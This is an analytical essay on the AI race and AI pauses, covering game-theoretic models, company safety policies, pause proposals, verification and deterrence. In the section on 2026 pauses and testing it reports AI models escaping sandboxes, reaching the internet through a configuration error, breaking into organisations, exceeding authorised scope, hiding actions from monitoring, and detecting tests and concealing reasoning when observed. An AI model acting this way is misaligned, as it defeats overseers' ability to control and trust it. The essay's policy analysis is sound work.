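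Any such estimate depends on what it compares. A comparison of released models can miss the most advanced systems, which companies may not have released. The lag between the best open model, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed one matches the national gap only if one country's best model is open and the other's is closed. A test of hacking skill shows who is ahead at hacking, but the gap in scientific research or robotics could be much wider or narrower.

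How wide the gap is affects how safely the leader can afford to proceed. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader can take every precaution while it continues to compete. With a 15% risk from racing, a winner-takes-all prize and the same uncertainty as in their main example (σ = 0.1), their formula gives these results against a rival that races:

| Lead, Δ | Leader's chance of winning if both race | Leader takes every precaution if catastrophe is at least this many times as bad as a safe win is good |
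|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0 (catastrophe need be no worse than losing) |

A leader that is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win. As the gap closes, the same care becomes much more likely to let the rival win. A narrow gap also gives the laggard more to gain from racing. If catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, racing against a careful leader raises the laggard's expected value by about 0.03 when it is 0.2 behind, but only by 0.005 when it is 0.5 behind. Even a small added penalty for racing could therefore persuade the more distant laggard not to race.

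The model's units are not months, so nobody can look up the American lead in the table. But the model does make Trump's position look odd, because a country with a large lead can be more cautious than one that is barely ahead. A president who says the lead is large and still refuses to slow down probably thinks the risk is small or privately doubts that the lead is safe.

### Which game fits

The American government's record fits a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock much better than a stag hunt. Trump and Bessent say openly that they want to stay ahead, and they pair this with controls that hold China back. Neither has said that the United States would slow down if China did. Trump's remarks in September point to a deadlock. The joint guardrails of November would move the United States towards a prisoner's dilemma if they included limits binding on both sides, but no text has been published.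 Jeffries and Ansari want more restraint than Trump does, and Ansari demands an immediate pause regardless of what China does.

The evidence on China is too thin to tell which of the three games fits. Xi's statements about human control are consistent with a stag hunt, in which China would hold back if it trusted the United States to do the same, but also with a government that is catching up as fast as it can and wants to look responsible. The rejection of the companies' calls doesn't settle the question, because those calls did not offer China an equal bargain.

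A conditional offer from either side would be more informative than another statement of principle. If Xi offered to stop training more capable models for as long as the United States did, and to let inspectors check, an American refusal would suggest that the US government was in a deadlock. Acceptance would rule out a deadlock but would not show whether the game was a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a government in either would accept an enforced agreement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

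## How companies use a lead

A company whose leaders fear AI must decide whether to join the race or stay out. Amodei already thought AI was dangerous when he helped found Anthropic, but he went ahead because he expected a careful company among the leaders to make the whole industry safer. Whether he was right depends on what Anthropic does with any lead it gains and how much its presence speeds up its competitors.

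### The case for staying at the frontier

A leading company can turn its own safety practices into industry norms. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice only to get the job, which would mislead competitors about what recruits care about.

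Safety researchers also learn more from strong models than from weak ones. In his September essay, Amodei compared alignment research on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A company that falls behind can't study the most dangerous models unless the leader gives it access.

The strongest reason to be ahead is that if a careful company is the first to build a system that might escape control, it can stop and work on safety until its nearest rival catches up. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he thinks a company can influence its competitors from behind, but a company in second place would not have this extra time for safety work.

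### Does a careful company speed up the others?

thezvi objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence pushes other companies to race as well. They may copy its safety practices too, but thezvi considers even those practices badly inadequate, so the exchange is a poor one. A forum post, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, raises a further doubt. Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if the company expects a real lead over more reckless developers, and with so many others racing it seems unlikely to get much of one.

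The post also considers the possible defence that, if several companies are already racing, one more may hardly change when superintelligence arrives. But the competitors that make Anthropic's effect on the pace small are likely to keep its lead small too.

If Anthropic's presence brings the dangerous moment forward by six months, and the company then spends a four-month lead on safety, the world loses six months of earlier safety research and gains four months of later research. Anthropic's presence then lowers the risk only if the rate of safety progress, *k*, is more than 1.5 times as high in those four months as it would have been in the lost six. Bostrom assumes that research speeds up sharply once developers have the finished system, which would easily meet this condition, but he chose his rates for illustration.

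### What a lead buys

Suppose the leader's system would carry a 20% risk if launched at once. With *k* = 1, four months of safety work bring the risk down to about 14%, and two years bring it to under 3%. Other rates give very different results:

| Rate of safety progress, *k* | Risk after six weeks | After four months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.9% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 19.5% | 18.7% | 13.4% |
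| 1 | 17.8% | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 7.4% | 0.05% |

*k* has not been measured, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. If Amodei expects two extra years of alignment work to cut the risk by 80%, *k* is about 0.8, and four months would lower the risk from 20% to about 15%. To reach 5% in four months, *k* would have to be above 4, meaning that research would remove about 98% of the remaining risk each year.

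A lead is also worth more to someone who sees more danger. With *k* = 1, four months of work remove 11 percentage points of risk if the risk starts at 40%, as Lund estimates, but only about half a point if it starts at 2%, as Ward estimates. If Ward ran the company, he might reasonably prefer to keep the lead.

These figures cover only the leader's own system. Suppose a rival launches four months later, with a 30% risk of catastrophe that the leader cannot change. If the leader launches at once, the chance that at least one of the two systems causes a catastrophe is 44% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). Spending the four months on safety first lowers this only to 40%. The leader's system would have to prevent a catastrophe from the rival's to achieve the full six-point benefit. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI, but a few months may be too little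 time to set up that defence.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise to hold back whatever its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules first published in 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company dropped this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it admitted that this had not happened yet.

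Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
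| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic is therefore promising to act like a player in a stag hunt, who holds back if the others do. It has not promised any delay if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic rewrote the policy for that situation, which is probably the most likely one, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

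*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a second reason for the change. Under the old rules, declaring a model dangerous might have forced a company to pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it. Under the new rules, Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and the policy gives no number of months, so a company that wants to keep going has a similar motive to judge its lead small.

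Anthropic's policy provides some protection against this. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks that competitors pose anyway, its board and an oversight trust must both approve the decision. It must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks fit. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contained the appendix on competitors.

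Other companies had already made their restraint depend on rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise much, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's exception applied only after a rival had released a high-risk system, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse when a rival is merely close.

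In June 2026, Anthropic backed a pause in AI development, but only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down". His doubt is understandable, since a single refusal would release Anthropic from its offer, but a company that wanted everyone to stop might make the same offer because stopping alone could achieve little.

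### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals:

| Company and date | Trigger | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment | Training by reward of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
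| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training by reward | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training by reward and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The model's planned October release | Shelved |
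| Anthropic, November | None; Amodei called it a precaution | The first stage of training its next model, and the general release of some advanced models | At least six weeks for the training |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the restart date. Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

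OpenAI used its September pause to let teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not checked the repairs.

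Anthropic's November delay is the only one in the table not prompted by an incident, and it was still in force at the start of December. The company wanted to protect its models better against theft and make their behaviour more reliable. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026). Anthropic also moved technical staff to safety and security work, and is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop a stronger one (Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*).

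The staff transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, because more researchers working on safety would raise *k*. On the assumptions used above, with *k* = 1, six more weeks of safety work before the dangerous moment would cut a 20% risk by about two percentage points. But Lifland expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which would cut the risk by less than 0.2 points.

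Rivals kept releasing models during the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 since mid-October and claimed first place on an index of coding agents for the last, released on 18 November. Google must have done most of the work on these models before Anthropic's delay began, so their success is little evidence of how far the delay set Anthropic back. Any setback should become visible in 2027, when Anthropic's next model comes out later than it would have without the delay.

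The clearest case of a company giving up part of its lead came earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later estimated that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches. But withholding a model from customers does not necessarily slow frontier development, because the company can keep using the model for its own research.

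These episodes show that a company will sometimes pause even when its rivals don't. They are much weaker evidence that a company would accept a large loss to make everyone else safer. Escaped agents and stolen models harm the company that built them, so even a selfish company would sometimes pause to fix its security. The pauses were also short. If a typical lead of "a few months" means three months, OpenAI's 11-day pause used up about an eighth of it, and Anthropic's six-week pause would use up about half.

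Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for its delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic did mention the delay in October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which is some evidence that it is real, since a false statement there carries legal risk. In the same document, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed restraint, but they did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

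### Amodei's plan and the replies

A company that slows down alone risks losing its place, and Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was an attempt to get the others to slow down too. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
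- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some useful agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

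Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

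Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down, so Altman's promise to do so is little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a speed limit. Even this promise has been hard to keep in full, as thezvi reports that the companies are giving evaluators less than employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Employees have also called for a slower pace, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's essay links to. They could have more influence than their numbers alone would give them. If recruitment spreads safety practices the way Amodei describes, staff who prefer to work for a company that slows down can put that company at less of a disadvantage when it does.

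China is the plan's hardest problem. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. But he estimates that the American lead is at most as long as the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain, so an American slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. The Indian Express reports that, besides export controls, he therefore wants stronger protection against model theft and measures to stop rivals from training on the outputs of American models. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, at least when measured by China's ability to push the frontier forward by itself.

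Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make manufacturing, energy and alliances irrelevant.

If every country stopped together, Amodei could no longer object to a pause because of authoritarian rivals, but he could still point to the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, a question first asked by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. If he would, he disagrees with people who want to stop about whether such an agreement is possible. thezvi suspects that he would oppose even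 a pause that included everyone.

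## What a pause would have to achieve, and how it could fail

Even a pause that every country joined could fail. Some developers might carry on in secret, or everyone might wait for years and learn little about safety. The likelihood of each failure depends on what the pause stops and what starts and ends it.

### What the proposals would stop

The 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, "for at least 6 months", as quoted in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

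Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose has no time limit, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also drafted an international agreement that would stop large-scale AI training.

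In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, describes a pause that the United States and China would prepare in advance. They would agree on "red lines" that start it and "green lines" that end it. Bostrom prefers a short pause once developers have a system they could launch.

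| Proposal | What stops | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | The laboratories' agreement | At least six months pass |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | A prohibition | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced AI, its infrastructure and research on algorithms | A treaty | No set end |
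| Hardwired pause | Training of frontier models, and production of chips for it | A halt in chip production | About ten years pass |
| Red and green lines | Training of new models | An agreed sign of danger | Agreed evidence of control |
| Bostrom's short pause | Launch of a finished system | The system is ready | Months or a few years pass, or tests succeed |

These proposals do not state a risk threshold, but the length of a pause implies one. A year's delay leads to the deaths of at most 0.8% of people now alive, so to be worthwhile for them, a six-month pause has to lower the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points and a ten-year pause by about 8 points. If *k* is 0.2, six months of research removes about a tenth of the risk and ten years removes 86% of it. The six-month pause is then worthwhile if the starting risk is above about 4%, and the ten-year pause if it is above about 9%.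 If *k* is only 0.05, these thresholds rise to 16% and 20%. Someone who also counts future generations would support either pause at a much lower risk.

A permanent ban is harder to justify on grounds of life expectancy. On Bostrom's simplest calculation, never building superintelligence is the better choice only if the risk is above 97%. Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain, but someone could support their ban without agreeing. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and no gain in lifespan, a 5% risk is enough to make never building it better than building it now. Signing the 2025 statement implies even less about how high someone thinks the present risk is. People who put it at 5% and at 90% could both sign, provided they want it to be very low before anyone goes ahead.

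### How likely a pause must be to hold

Suppose that continuing at full speed carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. A pause that holds would cut the risk to 10%. A pause that leaks, because careful developers stop while others carry on, would raise it to 24%. If *h* is the chance that the pause holds, the average risk with a pause is

10% × *h* + 24% × (1 − *h*)

This is below 20% when *h* is above 4/14, or about 29%. That threshold is the harm a leak would do (4 points) divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of success (10 points). Leaving aside the downsides of delay, a pause can therefore be worth trying even if it will probably leak.

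If a pause that holds always halves the risk and a leak always raises it by a fifth, a pause needs a 29% chance of holding to break even. That figure is the same at any starting risk, because the benefit and the harm both grow in proportion to it. But a leak might instead add a fixed 4 points, perhaps because it gives the lead to one particular careless developer. The required chance then falls steeply as the starting risk rises. Counting the deaths during a one-year delay, at 0.8 points, also makes the required chance fall as the starting risk rises.

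| Starting risk | Leak raises risk by a fifth | Leak adds 4 points | Leak raises risk by a fifth, and a year's deaths count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Ward) | 29% | 80% | 86% |
| 5% | 29% | 62% | 51% |
| 20% | 29% | 29% | 34% |
| 40% (Lund) | 29% | 17% | 31% |

In either of the last two columns, Ward would have to be nearly sure that the pause would hold in order to support it. Lund could support a pause that was more likely to leak than not.

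The example uses an optimistic estimate of how quickly a pause would reduce the risk. Halving the risk within a year would require *k* to be about 0.7. At *k* = 0.2, it would take three and a half years, and few governments would find it easy to keep a pause going that long.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In several of them, development might continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. The usual reason for expecting this, given in an article in Mint, is that the United States and China are both desperately afraid of falling behind.

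The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. If the leading developer slows down on its own, there is no treaty to break, and the pause ends once a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind relatively attractive, but a lead of a few months allows only a short pause. A government can hold its companies back for longer. But if it exempts national security work, development may shift to the military, with less openness, more interest in destructive uses and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power.

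An international prohibition could close the military loophole if it covered every frontier project and let inspectors verify compliance. But countries could then accuse each other of violating it, and Bostrom warns that such accusations could themselves cause a conflict. He also warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a ban tightly could push the world towards totalitarian rule. A smaller agreement might avoid some of these risks. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, both governments could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres were idle.

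### More chips and better algorithms at the restart

A pause in training does not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. If the computing power available to developers doubled every year, they would have eight times as much after a three-year pause. They could then use this untapped capacity, called an *overhang*, to make several years' progress at once, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. In the worst case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, after which nobody can govern them.

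The forum commenter yams, in *yams s shortform*, calls the argument almost indefensible now that AI progress has accelerated chip production so much. If AI companies' spending fills the data centres, a halt to training should slow the growth in chips too. This is a good reply to the assumption that chip production would grow at the same rate with or without a pause. It is weaker if people go on using existing models, as most proposals would allow, because companies would still buy chips to run them. Many of those chips could later train new models, which the hardwired pause is meant to prevent.

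An overhang can even make an early pause safer, according to Gan. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the pause, when the laboratory's first model is not very dangerous. It later reduces the hazard by 0.201, because the laboratory has more computing power by then and spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. The net reduction would lower a 75% risk to about 70%. If the pause starts later, the model held during it is more dangerous, and there is less hazard left to reduce afterwards. The increase and the reduction are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk.

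The result depends on assuming that doubling the speed of development only doubles the danger of each month. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more steeply than speed, rushing to catch up could add risk, as people who worry about an overhang expect. Gan would pause early. Bostrom would pause late because, in his main model, holding a finished system without releasing it is safe and studying it is unusually productive. Choosing when to pause therefore requires judging how dangerous an unreleased system is and how much researchers can learn from it.

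A pause also lets rivals that continue catch up with the leader. Even if nobody cheats, a limit on the most capable models gives those behind time to reach it. The leading countries or companies would then restart at about the same level, and in models of the race, close rivals are the most tempted to cut corners on safety. An agreement that did not cover the pace of development after the restart could lose much of what the pause had gained.

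### Time that teaches nothing

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, lists three things developers need to do to make advanced AI safer: learn how to build each new level of capability safely, judge how risky the next step is, and hold back when it is too risky. A pause accomplishes only the third.

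People disagree about whether the other two would improve during a pause. One argument for racing, set out by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that alignment research may depend on more capable AI, so a pause could stall it too. If a pause lowered *k* from 0.2 to 0.05, a year of it would reduce a 20% risk to 19% instead of 16.4%. But researchers are far from understanding the models they already have, and could keep studying them during a pause. The argument is therefore strongest against a very long pause, or one that came before models had any resemblance to the dangerous ones.

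Bostrom adds that if a premature pause achieves nothing, people may refuse a later one that would help. Poorly designed rules could also fill researchers' time with paperwork that doesn't reduce the real dangers.

A pause that ends when developers prove their systems safe depends on good tests. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript, describes the difficulty of testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The outside testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. If testing is still this limited, nobody could yet say whether a developer had met one of the "green lines". A government would then have to choose between ending the pause on weak evidence and continuing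 it without knowing what evidence would be enough.

A rule that stops a developer only when its model reaches a dangerous capability takes effect late, since by then someone could steal the model or it might try to escape. A ceiling on computing power takes effect earlier, but better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so the ceiling would have to come down over time to keep capability from rising.

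### A halt that never ends

Besides endless postponement, Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become permanent. He thinks this is more likely if the pause comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence itself shameful, and even more likely under a tight worldwide prohibition, which leaves nowhere for development to continue. So the stronger enforcement that keeps developers from evading a pause may also make it harder to end.

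In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that AI development would not restart for an extremely long time after a pause, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do so much good. She compares the worry to a burning person refusing to let anyone put out the fire in case they can never get warm again. In her view, those who insist on building now trust their own generation's power to act far more than that of later generations.

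wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, takes the opposite view and gives a mechanism. Recent progress has come largely from rapidly growing investment, and investors are easily frightened. Once they leave, the money may not return, and only the slow improvement of chips would be left to drive progress. But a slow restart is very different from no restart. An "AI winter" of 20 years would be a disaster for an 80-year-old who hoped for a cure for ageing, and a minor delay for humanity as a whole.

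The risk that a pause becomes permanent matters more when success is worth more. Suppose again that a pause would cut the extinction risk from 20% to 10%, and ignore any losses from delay. If *V* = 35, as in Bostrom's calculation with 1,400-year lives, launching now is worth 28, launching after the pause is worth 31.5, and never launching is worth 1. The pause is then a mistake if the chance that it never ends is more than about 11%. With *V* = 2, the threshold is 25%. With *V* = 1.25, launching now is no better than never launching, so the pause is worthwhile however likely it is to become permanent. Grace's claim therefore matters most to those who expect the most from superintelligence, who are also the least likely to accept it without further evidence.

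Grace also thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation. She argues that the usual harm from bad rules is unintended slowing, which is very minor compared with the danger. This is a good reply to the complaint about bureaucracy, but not to the fear that a badly designed pause would let less careful developers take the lead, because that would increase the danger itself.

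### If the campaign fails

A campaign for a pause can do harm without producing a pause. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens soon, people may stop listening to the people who gave them. The campaign might also convince governments that AI is too important to lose, or make companies defensive and lead them to push out their safety researchers. Bostrom also worries about extremism and polarised opinion. Grace disagrees with those who see the public as an unpredictable force that is better left uninvolved, and doubts that involving it is very dangerous.

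Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that tell companies and countries to stop alone and employees to quit. He calls this approach SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He argues that if it persuades only the most careful people, and no global pause follows, the less careful will build superintelligence without them. thezvi disputes this in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* and thinks people who resign from leading laboratories and raise the alarm obviously do some good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a milder version in which one company pauses, moves its staff to other work and resumes if nobody follows.

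The break-even rule also applies to a campaign for a pause. If a failed campaign raised the risk from 20% to 21%, and a successful one brought a pause that cut it to 10%, the campaign would be worth running if its chance of success were above 1 in 11. Alexander's concern is reasonable if success is less likely than that, or if losing careful staff would add much more than one percentage point to the risk. So far there is little evidence on how likely a campaign is to succeed or how much losing those staff would raise the risk.

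### What inspectors could check

Good verification lets a country commit to a pause without relying on its rival's word. It also limits the damage if the rival cheats. If inspectors discovered cheating early enough for the honest side to resume at a risk of 22% instead of 24%, the pause in the example would need a 17% chance of holding instead of 29%.

Chips are the natural place to start monitoring a pause. Frontier training needs huge numbers of them, and a few companies make most of the supply, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and track them to data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement proposed in 2025 that would try to locate every sizeable cluster of AI chips worldwide. Inspectors would then check that the chips were used only for permitted work, such as running existing models, and not for large-scale training.

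Where some training is still allowed, inspectors could also review developers' methods and data, in case a small training run is being used to test a forbidden new technique. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, since the methods are among a company's most valuable secrets. It also works only in places inspectors know about, so somebody could develop a better algorithm in a hidden data centre and use it there.

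Automated research makes the problem harder, because a permitted model that is good enough to do AI research can produce the advances that the agreement forbids. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was using a model this way. The hardwired pause has the same weakness. Its chips could keep running today's models, and 80,000 Hours reports OpenAI's claim that its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers do. Holliday suggests that the chips could run only approved models, but some of those might be able to do research.

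In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin School concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many of the agreements they examined without speculative advances in technology, though the more demanding kinds would need considerable preparation. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests that monitoring data centres could be less intrusive than existing nuclear inspections. The political side is much less advanced. The United States and China have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but have announced no inspections of each other's data centres.

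A short halt to the largest training runs is the easiest kind of pause to verify, because big data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can see whether they are idle. A long ban on developing better algorithms is the hardest, and verification gets harder each year as the same work needs fewer chips.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Some strategists want to avoid both a race and a formal pause. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage. If one country tried to dominate the world with AI, the others would disable its projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the major powers are already in this position.

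Under this plan, a country would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, which answers Hunter Ash's objection that a country without superintelligence cannot retaliate against a rival that has one. The chance of success needed to deter the rival depends on what the rival could gain or lose. If it would lose as much from a failed bid as it would gain from a successful one, the threat deters it once sabotage has at least an even chance of working.

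The main difficulty is knowing when to strike. A nuclear attack is obvious, but the last steps to superintelligence might happen inside an ordinary-looking data centre. A rival that waits for proof may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion it could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway. A country can also spread its chips over many sites, bury them or defend them. Even successful sabotage only delays a determined project, unless the two sides use the delay to reach an agreement.

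Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" may be an alternative to racing, but they also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They think such a war is especially likely when a country cannot convincingly promise not to use AI to dominate others. The threat of sabotage works best when each government can tell whether the other is building a normal AI industry or seeking domination, and governments that know this much about each other could probably verify a pause too.

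### Preparing to survive a rival's success

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a defensive alternative to trying to win the race or restrict its pace. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then have less to gain from an attack, and the United States would still have options even if it came second in the race. They take the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

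This strategy directly reduces leadership value because it makes a rival's success less harmful. A government that expected to survive second place could be much more careful. It could also adopt the strategy alone, without a treaty or inspectors.

The weakness of resilience is that it leaves the pace of development unchanged. Defences against a rival's weapons would do little against a superintelligence that escaped from its developers, so somebody like Lund would still want a pause. The strategy also assumes that defences can keep up with whatever AI makes possible. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a year or two could make other countries' weapons obsolete, resilience might only delay defeat.

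Making the American AI industry able to withstand attack, as Frelinger and Mueller want, is also hard to combine with deterrence by sabotage. The deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe requires data centres to stay vulnerable so that rivals can stop a bid for domination. If the United States hardened its data centres, China might see the defences as preparation for such a bid and have more reason to strike before they were complete.

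## Which safety research each course calls for

Safety researchers have to choose their projects before they know which course governments and companies will take. If someone builds a dangerous system in two years, a theory that takes six years to develop will come too late to help. Quick fixes for today's models, on the other hand, would be a poor use of a ten-year pause.

Suppose a team can develop either a method that will be ready in two months and cut the risk of catastrophe by 10%, or a theory of alignment that will take six years and cut it by 60%. Only a long pause would leave time for the theory. If the chance of such a pause is *p*, working on the theory cuts the risk by 60% × *p* on average, so it is the better project when *p* is above one in six.

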